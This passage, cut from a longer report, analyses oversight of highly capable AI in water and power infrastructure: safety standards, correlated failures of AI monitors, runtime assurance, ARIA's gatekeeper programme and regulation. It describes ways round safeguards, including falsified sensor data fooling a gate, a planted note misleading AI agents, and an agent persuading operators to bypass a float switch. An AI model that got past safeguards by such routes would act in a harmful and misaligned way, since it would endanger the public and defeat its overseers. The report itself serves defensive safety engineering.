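| Accountability | The institution explains itself and faces sanctions | Central banks | Legislators can't judge the explanation |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictator, with a six-month limit | The AI must accept limits it could overcome |
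| Non-domination | People can contest its decisions | The European Commission | It could interfere at will, even if it never does |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | It does most things better, so its remit grows |
| Resilience | The wider system survives its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system |

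The hypothetical case is a "bounded superintelligent authority", an AI far more capable than any person or institution that holds a defined public role. The constitution limits it to one domain, and lower levels of government keep all other powers. People can override, suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. In infrastructure, such an AI might decide which regions lose power during a shortage.

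Rost finds structural failures on four of the six dimensions. Better institutions might fix two of them, subsidiarity and resilience, for example through courts that enforce the AI's remit and several AIs that check one another. Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet for the other two, legitimacy and non-domination. The remaining dimensions, accountability and corrigibility, depend on technical progress, though Rost concedes that this view may be too optimistic about accountability.

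A central bank can be vague about its reasoning and still answer to legislators, who have their own economists, can see whether inflation is on target, and can replace the bank's leaders if its answers are poor. A weakness in one check does not disable the others. With a highly capable AI, however, citizens assessing its reasons, legislators judging its performance and opponents contesting its decisions would all rely on the same ability to evaluate it. If they lacked that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together.

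Part of this result is true by definition. Rost calls a difference in capability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so radical differences necessarily break those checks. The open question is whether a particular AI has reached that point. A related objection is that a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail on dimensions taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same dimensions. This defends the choice of dimensions but doesn't help to determine when a difference becomes radical.

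The second premise is also open to doubt. An AI's reasoning may be hidden only because people lack the tools to read it, which is an engineering problem. Rost expects a superintelligent AI's reasoning to be beyond human understanding, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't. Rost accepts that the assessment would change substantially if this were wrong.

Infrastructure is a fairly favourable case for overseers, because they can often judge results without following the AI's reasoning. They can check whether the taps run, and a float switch cuts a pump's motor however the software works. Rost suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. This works for daily supply but badly for rare disasters, since even ten years without an outage is weak evidence that a system is safe. If the AI decides to keep less spare generating capacity,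 for example, the only sign of a mistake might be a blackout years later. Rost also warns that a very capable AI could influence the measures by which people judge it.

Rost's account of how a limited remit grows also supports the dependence argument. Legislators give the AI more tasks because it did the first ones well. In an emergency it goes beyond its remit, and officials approve the action afterwards because it worked. The remit is also vague from the start, because an AI in charge of electricity soon has reasons to manage heating and transport.

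### Permissions before intelligence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a way around much of this. If people can't judge how a very intelligent system thinks, they can still decide what it may do. The argument uses three terms in a special sense:

- Intelligence (I) is how well a system picks hypotheses that turn out to be right, given fixed knowledge and computing power.
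- Knowledge (K) is what it can look up without running experiments or gaining new permissions.
- Control (C) is the set of actions it is able and permitted to take. This is the AI's control over the world, not people's control over the AI.

Luuk scores each from 0 to 1 and combines them into "competence", the system's ability to affect the world:

competence = IKC + KC + C = C × (IK + K + 1)

With all three variables at 1, competence is 3. Cutting intelligence to 0.1 lowers it to 2.1, and cutting control to 0.1 lowers it to 0.3. Control has the larger effect only because the formula multiplies everything else by it. Luuk describes the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law, so it makes the argument clear but isn't evidence for it.

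Luuk's remaining premises are that intelligence helps a system choose what to try, but that each attempt and each required approval still takes time. If so, a more intelligent system gains only limited speed, and people can reduce its advantage by adding approvals.

The mathematics starts with a system choosing among hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, it picks the best one. Otherwise it picks at random. The chance that a given pick is productive is:

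π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

The advantage of a more intelligent system over a less intelligent one is the ratio of their chances:

M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

A perfect chooser (β = 1.0) has π = 1, while an ordinary one (β = 0.1) has π = 0.1 + 0.9r. The perfect chooser is therefore M = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9r) times as fast. If every hypothesis is productive (r = 1), M is 1 and intelligence makes no difference. M is about 5.3 at r = 0.1 and about 9.2 at r = 0.01. As r approaches 0, M approaches 10, so the perfect chooser is at most ten times as fast, however hard the problem.

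That ceiling is less reassuring than it sounds because it is the ratio of the two β values, so a comparison with β = 0.001 would give a ceiling of 1,000. Nobody has measured β for a real AI system or engineer.

Luuk then ran a simulation in which an agent explores 100 real hypotheses. Confirming one can raise the agent's score by an amount that depends on some of the others. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. In the main digital scenario, there are nine useless hypotheses for every real one, the agent starts with 10 per cent of the real ones confirmed, and each test takes one unit of time. In the physical scenario, each test takes 100 units. Luuk ran every combination of five intelligence levels and six scenarios 100 times, for a total of 3,000 runs.

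Luuk represented institutional safeguards by adding authorisation delays to ten hypotheses that many others depended on. In the digital scenario, testing one of these took 20 times as long as usual. The table shows the average time agents needed to complete all the gains they could find.

| Digital scenario | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Highly intelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
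| No authorisation delays | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Ten authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |

The ceiling here is 9, because the more intelligent agent has a β of 0.9. The delays made that agent 4.9 times slower and the ordinary one 1.6 times slower. The intelligent agent slowed more because it wasted little time to begin with and put off the slow steps until the end, when it had to wait for them all. In the physical scenario, where an authorisation took five times as long as a normal test, the intelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.9× to 5.5×.

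Luuk concludes that such delays hold back intelligent systems disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, but the delays added 41 units of time for the intelligent agent and about 56 for the ordinary one. Even with the delays, the intelligent agent finished well before an ordinary agent that faced none. Limiting intelligence also slowed the agent more than the delays did, since an agent with a β of 0.1 and no delays took 90.3 units, against 51.5 for the intelligent agent with delays. Luuk responds with three reasonable points that don't come from the simulation: less intelligent systems are less useful, somebody else would build the intelligent one anyway, and a less intelligent system with wide permissions can still do great harm.

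A bigger limitation is that authorisation in the model is only a delay, after which the agent always gets to proceed. At a real utility, an authorisation is a judgement that can be mistaken. The engineer on duty might approve a dangerous change to a tank limit or refuse a necessary one, and a more intelligent agent might write a more persuasive request. Luuk discusses persuasion separately and argues that it will have little effect if several people must approve through independent channels, but the simulation doesn't test this. A delay by itself is still useful because it gives people more time to notice a problem, provided they use that time well.

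Luuk's argument about slow experiments also matters less for infrastructure than for new weapons. An AI trying to develop a new material would have to wait for laboratory results, however intelligent it was. The pumps, valves and chlorine at a water utility already exist, and an agent needs only access to them. Luuk calls this route a "disaster waiting to happen" and recommends "physics in the loop" as a defence, such as a physical key that someone has to turn before a critical command takes effect. Luuk concedes that permissions can't stop an agent that gets past them and acts before anyone responds, which is most likely where everything is digital. Luuk also concedes that commercial pressure tends to weaken approval steps over time.

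Luuk also wants AI systems to give only advice by default. Danielsson and Uthemann would reply that advice turns into decisions once people can't do the work themselves. Withholding permissions from an AI limits it only while the people who hold those permissions can still refuse its suggestions. For example, an agent at a utility might have no permission to move a valve, while an operator who no longer understands the network moves it whenever the agent suggests it. The agent's C is then close to zero on paper but may be close to 1 in practice.

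### What control theory adds

Control theory is the mathematics that engineers use to design thermostats and autopilots. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that AI safety researchers should use more of it, and proposes a ten-layer "Alignment Control Stack" to show where each kind of control applies. The lowest four layers are hardware, system software, the AI framework and the model's architecture. The next three are training, the model's behaviour and the tools for interpreting the model. The top three are human preferences, interactions among agents, and society, which includes laws and audits.

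Perrier briefly mentions two ideas from control theory that are especially relevant to oversight. A system is observable if one can work out its internal state from the available measurements. It is controllable if the available inputs can move it to any state.

Suppose a tenth of the water in an upper tank runs into a lower tank of the same size every hour, and nothing else flows in or out. The only sensor is in the lower tank. If the lower level rises by 0.3 metres in an hour, the upper level must have been 3 metres, so the system is observable even though nobody measures the upper tank. Now suppose the only pump can add or remove water in the lower tank. The operator knows the upper level but can't change it, so the system isn't controllable. An outside evaluator who can inspect an AI company but not give it orders is in a similar position.

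Perrier's own worked example links two layers. Training adjusts a model's weights, and a safety score measures the resulting behaviour:

next weights = weights − adjustment + noise

score = c × weights + noise

Here c is a list of numbers setting how much each weight counts towards the score. Perrier estimates the weights from the score and uses the estimate to choose the next adjustment. But with more than one weight, this example fails the standard test for observability. If the score is the sum of two weights, a score of 5 could come from 2 and 3 or from 5 and 0, and further readings give only the same sum. An overseer could hold the score at a safe value without knowing which model produced it, and two models with the same score could behave differently in situations the score doesn't cover. Regulators who see only test results have this problem with real models.

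A decision at one layer of the stack also affects the layers above it, so bad training data can undermine a good safety filter. A regulator who finds harm at the top can correct it only through changes lower down, such as new training data or tighter limits on what the system can do. Perrier notes that laws and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology.

Separate AI systems can also disturb one another. Suppose a grid is short by an amount d, and each of n agents independently adds enough power to cover the whole shortage:

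next shortage = d − n × d = (1 − n)d

If several AI agents balance a power grid and each tries to correct the whole imbalance by itself, they can overcorrect. One agent facing a shortage of 100 megawatts solves the problem. Two agents turn the shortage into a surplus of 100 megawatts, then back into a shortage, and keep alternating. With three, the error doubles every round. Each agent would pass a test on its own, so somebody with authority over all of them has to check how they behave together.

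Critics object that modern AI is too complex for this kind of mathematics, with billions of parameters and behaviour that nobody designed. Perrier replies that control theory has methods for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. This reply is more convincing for systems like the Danish pump controller described earlier, which had a guarantee because its designers could state in advance how wrong its forecasts might be. Nobody can yet make such a statement about an agent that can plan and write its own code.

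Engineers can, however, model the equipment and assume the worst about the agent. If a tank holds 2,000 cubic metres and its outlet pipes can carry at most 800 an hour, no agent can empty it through them in less than two and a half hours, however intelligent it is. A utility could use that figure to decide how quickly its staff must be able to respond. The figure covers only the tank, so chlorine needs a separate limit, and nobody has an equation that predicts what would happen if the agent e-mailed the electricity supplier.

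## Engineering analysis of independent safeguards

Safeguards such as the float switch work no matter why the controller fails, which makes them attractive for AI that nobody can fully test. How well they protect people depends on how rarely a single fault disables both the safeguard and the controller. Engineers in refineries and chemical plants use established standards and simple arithmetic to assess this.

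### Layers of protection

Two international standards describe the method. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, uses both as benchmarks of good practice.

A process plant has two control systems. The basic process control system runs the plant from day to day. HSE notes that designers usually build this system for flexibility and output rather than accident prevention, and that its failure often leads to accidents. The safety instrumented system takes no action most of the time. Its sensors monitor for a dangerous condition, and its logic determines whether to trigger a "final element", such as a valve, that brings the plant to a safe state.

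In the first edition of IEC 61511, IEC (2003) counts any independent mechanism that reduces risk as a protection layer, including a safety instrumented system, a relief valve, a limit on the size of a tank of dangerous chemicals, or an emergency plan. IEC allows designers to rely very little on the basic control system, unless they build it to the safety standard too:

- They may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.
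- If they count it as a protection layer, they may not claim that it reduces risk by a factor of 10 or more.
- They must keep it separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system. The two may exchange information, and may share a device only if a failure of the control system would leave the safety function intact.

The IEC kept the clauses on protection layers and the basic control system in its later edition.

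These rules suit untrusted AI well. If a plant's safety case never relied on the control software, a company could replace that software with an AI agent and much of the case would still hold. However, unlike a fixed program, an agent that writes code might decide to edit the safety system's settings if it had a network connection to them. An agent might also push the plant towards its limits more often, so that the safety system has to act more often.

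### The arithmetic of two layers

Engineers rate a protection layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when it is needed. A layer with a probability of 0.01 fails once in a hundred demands, so it cuts the risk by a factor of 100. The IEC sorts safety functions into four levels by this probability. Level 1 covers 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level lowers that range tenfold. The IEC tells designers to avoid level 4 where reasonably possible because such performance is so hard to maintain.

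Two layers that each fail with probability p, for unrelated reasons, both fail with probability p². Real layers share some causes of failure, such as a power supply or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake twice. If β is the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause disabling both, then the chance that both fail is roughly:

P ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers failures with a common cause. The table uses p = 0.01 and one dangerous controller error every 11.4 years, the lowest rate that IEC lets designers assume.

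| β | Separate failures | Common cause | P | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 114,000 years |
| 0.1 | 0.000081 | 0.001 | about 0.0011 | 10,600 years |
| 0.5 | 0.000025 | 0.005 | about 0.005 | 2,300 years |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,100 years |

If a common cause accounts for only a tenth of failures (β = 0.1), the pair is almost eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if the layers were independent. The common cause then accounts for over 90 per cent of the remaining risk. Adding a third identical layer with the same common cause would lower P only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas reducing β to 0.01 would lower it to about 0.0002. IEC therefore requires designers to check whether layers are independent, diverse and physically separate, and whether one cause could disable several. One example it gives is material that plugs both the relief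 valves and the sensors.

The time between accidents also depends on how often the controller creates a demand on the layers. If an AI agent did so once a year, the 10,600 years in the table would fall to about 925, even with the same layers. IEC requires operators to compare the actual number of demands with the number that designers assumed, so they should be able to notice the increase.

Estimating p is harder for software. IEC distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn valve, from systematic failures, which come from a design flaw and disappear only when somebody changes the design. Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures from test records, but IEC accepts that they can't put reliable statistics on systematic failures, because the events that trigger them are hard to predict. An AI's mistakes are mostly systematic. A figure of 0.01 for a valve may summarise years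 of tests, but the same figure for an AI monitor would apply only to situations like those in its tests, and only until its developer changed the model.

### One AI checking another

A utility could use one AI agent to run its pumps and a second to check the first one's commands. This would be cheap, and the second AI might understand the first one's plans better than any person could. But if the two models share blind spots, the second will approve some of the first one's worst mistakes.

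Different language models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Pairs from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did pairs of more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Buying the monitor from another supplier therefore only partly protects against shared errors, and this protection may shrink as models improve.

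Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades another. Every grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. An AI monitor that works out the right command and compares it with the agent's would have the same weakness.

The 60 per cent agreement rate and β measure different things, so the rate should not be used as β in the formula. The agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, while β also depends on how often one model is wrong when the other is right.

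| Per 1,000 questions | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by each model | 100 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 6 | 48 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 60% |
| β that gives this number of joint failures | 0 | about 0.8 |

Two pairs of models can have the same agreement rate even if the models in pair A fail together no more often than chance predicts and those in pair B nearly always fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such pairs by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. On this measure, pair A would score 3 per cent and pair B 40 per cent. The study also adjusts for how tempting each wrong answer is, because unrelated models can easily give the same wrong answer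 to a trick question. The measure comes from exam questions, so it does not directly give the rate at which a monitor would miss a dangerous pump command.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily make a safeguard more reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, models that failed on a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Part of that gap comes from including weaker models in the vote, but even if 15 models were each right only 75 per cent of the time, a majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

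An AI monitor can still be worth having, because even with a β of 0.8 it would catch some errors that nothing else would. Counting it as a full protection layer would be a mistake, as would removing the float switch because the monitor seems more sophisticated.

### Runtime assurance

A simpler safeguard is less likely to share a complex controller's faults, and engineers can verify it more thoroughly. The computer scientist Lui Sha built the Simplex architecture on this idea. In a 2001 paper, as Crenshaw (2008) describes it, he combined a high-performance controller with a high-assurance one and switched between them. According to Foo's summary of the paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that reliability comes from a simple, reliable core for the critical functions, not from the degree of diversity.

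Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast, complicated program sorts the list, and a short program checks that the result is in order and no items are missing. If the result fails the check or arrives too late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a sorted list, even if the complicated program is full of bugs.

Checks on commands to physical equipment have to look ahead, because a wrong command to a pump must be caught before the tank overflows. The design has three parts: a complex controller, a simple backup, and the logic that switches between them, as in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides.

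1. The complex controller, which could be an AI agent, issues a command.
2. The switching logic reads the state of the plant. It works out whether the backup could still keep the plant within its limits after the worst that this controller could do before the next check.
3. If so, the command goes through.
4. If not, the backup takes over. It may run the plant badly, but engineers have verified that it runs it safely.
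5. The complex controller gets control back only once the plant has a margin again, and preferably once somebody has found out what went wrong.

Suppose a water tank must not rise above 10 metres. With every inlet open and nobody drawing water, the level rises by 0.5 metres a minute. The backup closes the inlet valves, which takes 4 minutes. During those minutes the level could rise by another 2 metres, so the backup must take over at 8:

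10 − (0.5 × 4) = 8 metres

A real design needs a little more margin. If the logic checks the level only once a minute, the water could rise undetected for up to a minute, so the switching point must drop to 7.5 metres. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 metres, it must drop further, to 7.3 metres. These figures, like the emptying time calculated earlier, do not depend on how intelligent the controller is.

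The switching point prevents the AI from using the top 2 metres of the tank, even when doing so would be safe, and managers who want the water will be tempted to raise it. Installing faster valves would be better. If the valves closed in one minute, the backup could activate at 9.5 metres.

Stopping the inflow also has to be safe. IEC defines a safe state as the state of the process when safety is achieved, and notes that some processes are in one only while they are continuously controlled. A tank with closed inlets will run dry, so the backup also needs a lower limit at which it starts a pump. A power grid is harder to protect because the backup has to find a safe combination of actions in time, rather than watch a single level. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), which puts a safety shield around a learning controller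 for a grid, methods with theoretical guarantees are hard to apply directly because operators choose among huge numbers of separate switching actions and mistakes have serious consequences.

### When the monitor has bad data

The 8-metre rule fails if the sensor reads 6 metres when the water is at 9 metres. If the AI relies on the same sensor, it will be wrong too, and the monitor's approval will not be an independent check.

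In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested this problem on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. An operator, an AI agent or any other controller could request that some installations export more power. Exporting more raises the voltage, which must stay within 5 per cent of its normal value. A safety gate used a physics model to predict the effect of each request and blocked those it predicted would break the limit. Both the gate and the agent relied on data that the solar equipment sent through its suppliers' cloud services.

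Xia then simulated an attacker who falsified this data to make the voltage look lower. Operators normally look for false readings by comparing instruments, but few instruments on a local grid measure the same things, so the false readings barely stood out. The gate approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests, even with a standard test for bad data.

An alternative gate took readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker didn't control. It added the predicted rise to the measured voltage and checked the sum against the limit:

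measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit + tolerance

This gate approved only 3.1 per cent of unsafe requests but rejected 22 per cent of safe ones. All the rejected safe requests would have brought the voltage to within 1 per cent of the limit. Xia deliberately chose requests near the limit, so both error rates would probably be lower in ordinary operation.

How the gate used the extra readings also mattered. Xia compared two gates set to reject equally many safe requests. The gate that mixed the same meter readings into the general estimate of the grid's state let the false data dilute the good data and approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 per cent for the alternative.

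After Xia closed one loophole in the alternative gate, attacks tailored to that gate still got 20 per cent of unsafe requests through, compared with 78 per cent for the gate with mixed data. Engineers who calculate a probability of failure on demand usually assume that demands arise independently of the safeguard's weaknesses. A human attacker, or perhaps a capable agent, can make the real probability several times higher by looking for those weaknesses.

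Xia also had Claude models make the requests. They often checked the data against the meters unprompted, but a planted note or a mistake in the network's records led them to approve unsafe actions. An enforced gate blocked nearly all of these because it sat outside the agent and its decisions did not depend on what the agent believed. When the models could call the gate as a tool, they used it in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations further. The remaining violations were unsafe requests that the gate missed. These models were cooperative, but a utility can't count on every future agent to be.

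### AI in the safety standards

Engineers have some guidance on AI but no settled rules. Some functional safety standards forbid AI outright, according to *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and IEC. The report offers a way to classify AI, based partly on how close the AI is to the safety system.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | It works inside the safety system, either making decisions or only diagnosing faults |
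| B | It helps engineers develop the safety system |
| C | It is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
| D | It is outside, and so well separated that it can't affect the safety function |

The other part is how well engineers can assure the AI. Existing standards are enough for class I, and class II needs additional methods. For class III, ISO and IEC knew of no method in 2024 that would reduce the risk sufficiently. An unbounded agent would presumably belong in class III, because nobody can specify in advance what it should do.

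At level D, designers can use the existing standards whatever the class of the AI. But an agent that runs a plant's pumps is at level C, even behind a good safety system, because it affects how often that system has to act. The report gives this as its own example of level C, where there is no known method for class III. The designers could try to return to level D by assuming that the agent will cause trouble constantly and building a safety system that can cope. Such a system would cost more, but its safety would no longer depend on how the agent behaves.

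The report also covers the designs described above, including non-AI backups and supervisors that keep an AI within fixed limits. Engineers may use AI in the monitor, but must consider how independent it is of the main system. They can make redundant AI systems more diverse by using separate teams, training data, hardware and sensors. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that separate teams alone would add less diversity than the other measures, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

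A series of more detailed specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. BSI, the British standards body, says the series will cover conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, which is the arrangement most relevant to unbounded agents. The third part, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute.

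### Gatekeepers and proofs

Some researchers want to extend this approach from tanks to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states what must not happen. A verifier produces a checkable assurance, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

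The tank is a small example. Its world model has two statements: the level rises by at most 0.5 metres a minute, and the backup stops the inflow within 4 minutes. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. The proof uses a safety margin, h:

h = 10 − level − 0.5 × (minutes the backup still needs)

While the AI is in charge, the backup still needs 4 minutes, so h is 8 minus the level. The backup takes over when h reaches zero. From then on, the level rises by at most 0.5 metres a minute, but the time the backup still needs falls by a minute every minute. This offsets the rise, so h can't drop below zero. When the backup has finished, h is 10 minus the level and still at least zero, so the tank hasn't overflowed. The proof covers every command the AI could give.

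Finding and proving such a margin for a whole grid would be very hard, but checking the proof would be much easier. A powerful but untrusted AI could therefore search for the proof, and a small, trusted program could check it. A proof that passed the check would be valid even if the AI had meant to deceive.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up this idea in a £59 million programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed that people and frontier AI together build a "gatekeeper". A call for proposals by ARIA (2025) described the gatekeeper's job as identifying and reducing the safety risks of other AI agents. For a power grid, a gatekeeper would allow an agent's decisions only if they came with a guarantee that the grid would stay within its limits.

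### Where the guarantee ends

A proof about a tank is reliable only if the two statements in its world model are true. Suppose the drawings leave out an old inlet pipe, and the level can actually rise by 0.8 metres a minute. If the backup takes over at 8 metres, the water could reach 11.2 metres before the valves close, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Testing the model's predictions isn't enough, because a model that predicts the level correctly on every ordinary day may never have been tested in the conditions in which the old pipe opens. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. The review mostly covers models that AI systems learn and plan with, but an engineer's equations can fail in similar ways.

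Designers have two partial remedies. They can make the model pessimistic, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend where feasible, for example by assuming a rise of 1 metre a minute. The backup would then take over at 6 metres, and the old pipe would do no harm. They can also compare the model with the plant while it runs. A rise of 0.6 metres in a minute would show that the model was wrong and could trigger the backup early. But a pessimistic model reduces capacity, and the comparison helps only if the first deviation from the model is small enough for the plant to survive.

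A specification can also leave out a harm. Engineers can add a separate limit for a known hazard, such as too much chlorine, but not for a harm that nobody has imagined. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, makes finding such omissions one of the main tasks for people. As AI takes over the search for proofs, most of the remaining trust rests on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit those most carefully.

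General agents raise a further problem because they write their own programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can block every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour and allow all the others, because it would have to answer a question that no program can answer for all programs. A finite blacklist cannot even block all the dangerous programs, since there are infinitely many. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about approving programs, which its title states.

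These theorems still allow a guardrail to block every dangerous program, provided it also blocks some safe ones. The tank's backup already works this way, because it takes over at 8 metres even if the AI was about to slow the pumps. A utility could likewise let an agent run only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would lose some useful programs, and the agent would be less general than the one the utility wanted to buy.

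The hardest cases are those in which an agent could cause harm without a dangerous program or pump command. It might persuade an operator to bypass the float switch, send a false report to the electricity supplier, or break into another company's network. No physical limit covers these actions, and nobody has a reliable model of the people who read the agent's messages, which a proof about these actions would need.

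Some of these routes still end at physical equipment, where old safeguards help. If an agent talks an operator into overfilling the tank, the float switch still cuts the motor. Bypasses are the obvious weak point, and IEC requires designers to specify how staff can override a safety function and how the override ends. A utility could also require a second person's approval, or a delay, before a bypass takes effect. Other routes, such as an attack on another company, don't involve the utility's equipment, so the utility has to limit the agent's network access and monitor its messages. Those controls can work, but they don't provide the firm limit that a pipe's capacity does.

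### What the ARIA programme has produced

In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team that was to receive £18 million to develop the machine learning for gatekeepers. It spent the money on tools for modelling and proof instead. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway.

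ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, though it let the first round finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was meant to show a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an open chat service, but companies had already made high-risk models openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

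Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, with a mathematical proof that its software does what it should. It would protect connections in power grids and water systems that once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet. HACMS, a US military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. A verified firewall would limit what an agent could reach, whatever the agent was trying to do, but it would not block unwise commands that its rules permitted.

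In energy, the clearest results come from SAGEflex, an Oxford project. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, it ran from February 2025 to May 2026. It aimed to coordinate large numbers of home batteries, heat pumps and electric vehicles, and to prepare its software for ARIA's gatekeeper. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the research group's own page, lists two key outputs: a method for coordinating devices and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid by adjusting their power use.

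In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained 1,000 small neural networks, each controlling one device in a simulated local grid using only local information. During training, a physics model calculated how far the devices' combined actions pushed the grid past its limits, and the method adjusted each network to reduce the violations. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation, and in tests on new data the method had among the lowest costs and violations of the methods compared.

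This result is useful for running a grid, but the 1,000 networks are not a gatekeeper, because their training penalises violations without ruling them out. There is no proof that a new combination of weather and demand won't cause a violation. A safety engineer would treat the networks as part of the control system and still want a protection layer behind them.

By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking the results. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper operating on a live power grid or water network, so the case for gatekeepers in infrastructure still rests on theory and the older record of simpler safeguards.

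### Who would require and inspect the safeguards

A float switch that a company installs by choice is an internal control, however well it works, because the company can raise the switching point, skip the tests or remove the switch. The IEC requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team, but that person can work for the same company.

The safeguard becomes part of a societal control function when an outside body can require it, inspect it and act if it is missing. In the UK, HSE already does much of this for chemical plants under the rules on major accident hazards. For a water or electricity utility, the natural candidate is the regulator that oversees its safety or reliability, if the law lets it impose such a duty. That regulator would need engineers who understand the plant, but fewer AI specialists than one that tried to judge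 the agent itself.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the safeguard share a sensor, network or AI model with the controller? | Wiring and network diagrams, with a test that disconnects the AI |
| Does it still work? | A test in the inspector's presence |
| How often does it have to act? | The log of its actions, compared with the rate that the designers assumed |
| Who has bypassed it, and for how long? | The bypass record, kept where the AI can't edit it |
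| Does the model match the plant? | The measured rise with every inlet open, compared with the assumed 0.5 metres a minute |

The inspector should ask again after the utility changes the AI or gives it new permissions. A new version of the model might make the old assumptions about demand wrong even if the float switch hasn't changed. The regulator also needs the authority to remove the AI from control of the equipment until the utility repairs the safeguard, which requires a fallback that can run the pumps in the meantime.

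Proofs also need inspection. Ammann points out that a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it, and that they need good reason to believe it applies to the system in use. A supplier could send a regulator a valid proof about an earlier version of the software. The regulator would therefore have to match the proof to the installed version, run the checking program itself, and have engineers compare the world model with the plant.

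Only a body with authority over many operators can look for common causes of failure across companies, such as an AI monitor or a brand of safety controller that many utilities share. Each company's calculation of β can be correct for its own plant and still exclude them. A regulator that kept a register of these components could see how many utilities rely on each one and require some of them to use an alternative.

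## What laws and official guidance require

A regulator can require a working float switch only if a law gives it that power. Lawmakers and agencies have begun to write rules for AI in critical infrastructure, but many are only advisory, and some of the binding ones don't apply yet. The text of a law can show who has a duty and who may enforce it, but not whether a utility carries out the duty or whether doing so would prevent an accident.

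### Official advice on AI in operational technology

The guidance that CISA and its eight partner agencies published in December 2025 covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. It addresses the owners and operators of critical infrastructure but binds none of them, because every action under it is voluntary. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI. Staff should learn how AI fails and keep the skills to run the plant without it. They might check a model's output against a second sensor, or against what they can see and hear.
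2. Consider whether to use AI in the plant at all. Operators should ask whether an established tool would do the job, and what the AI's supplier would be able to see and change.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Senior managers should commit to it, and staff should test an AI system away from live equipment first.
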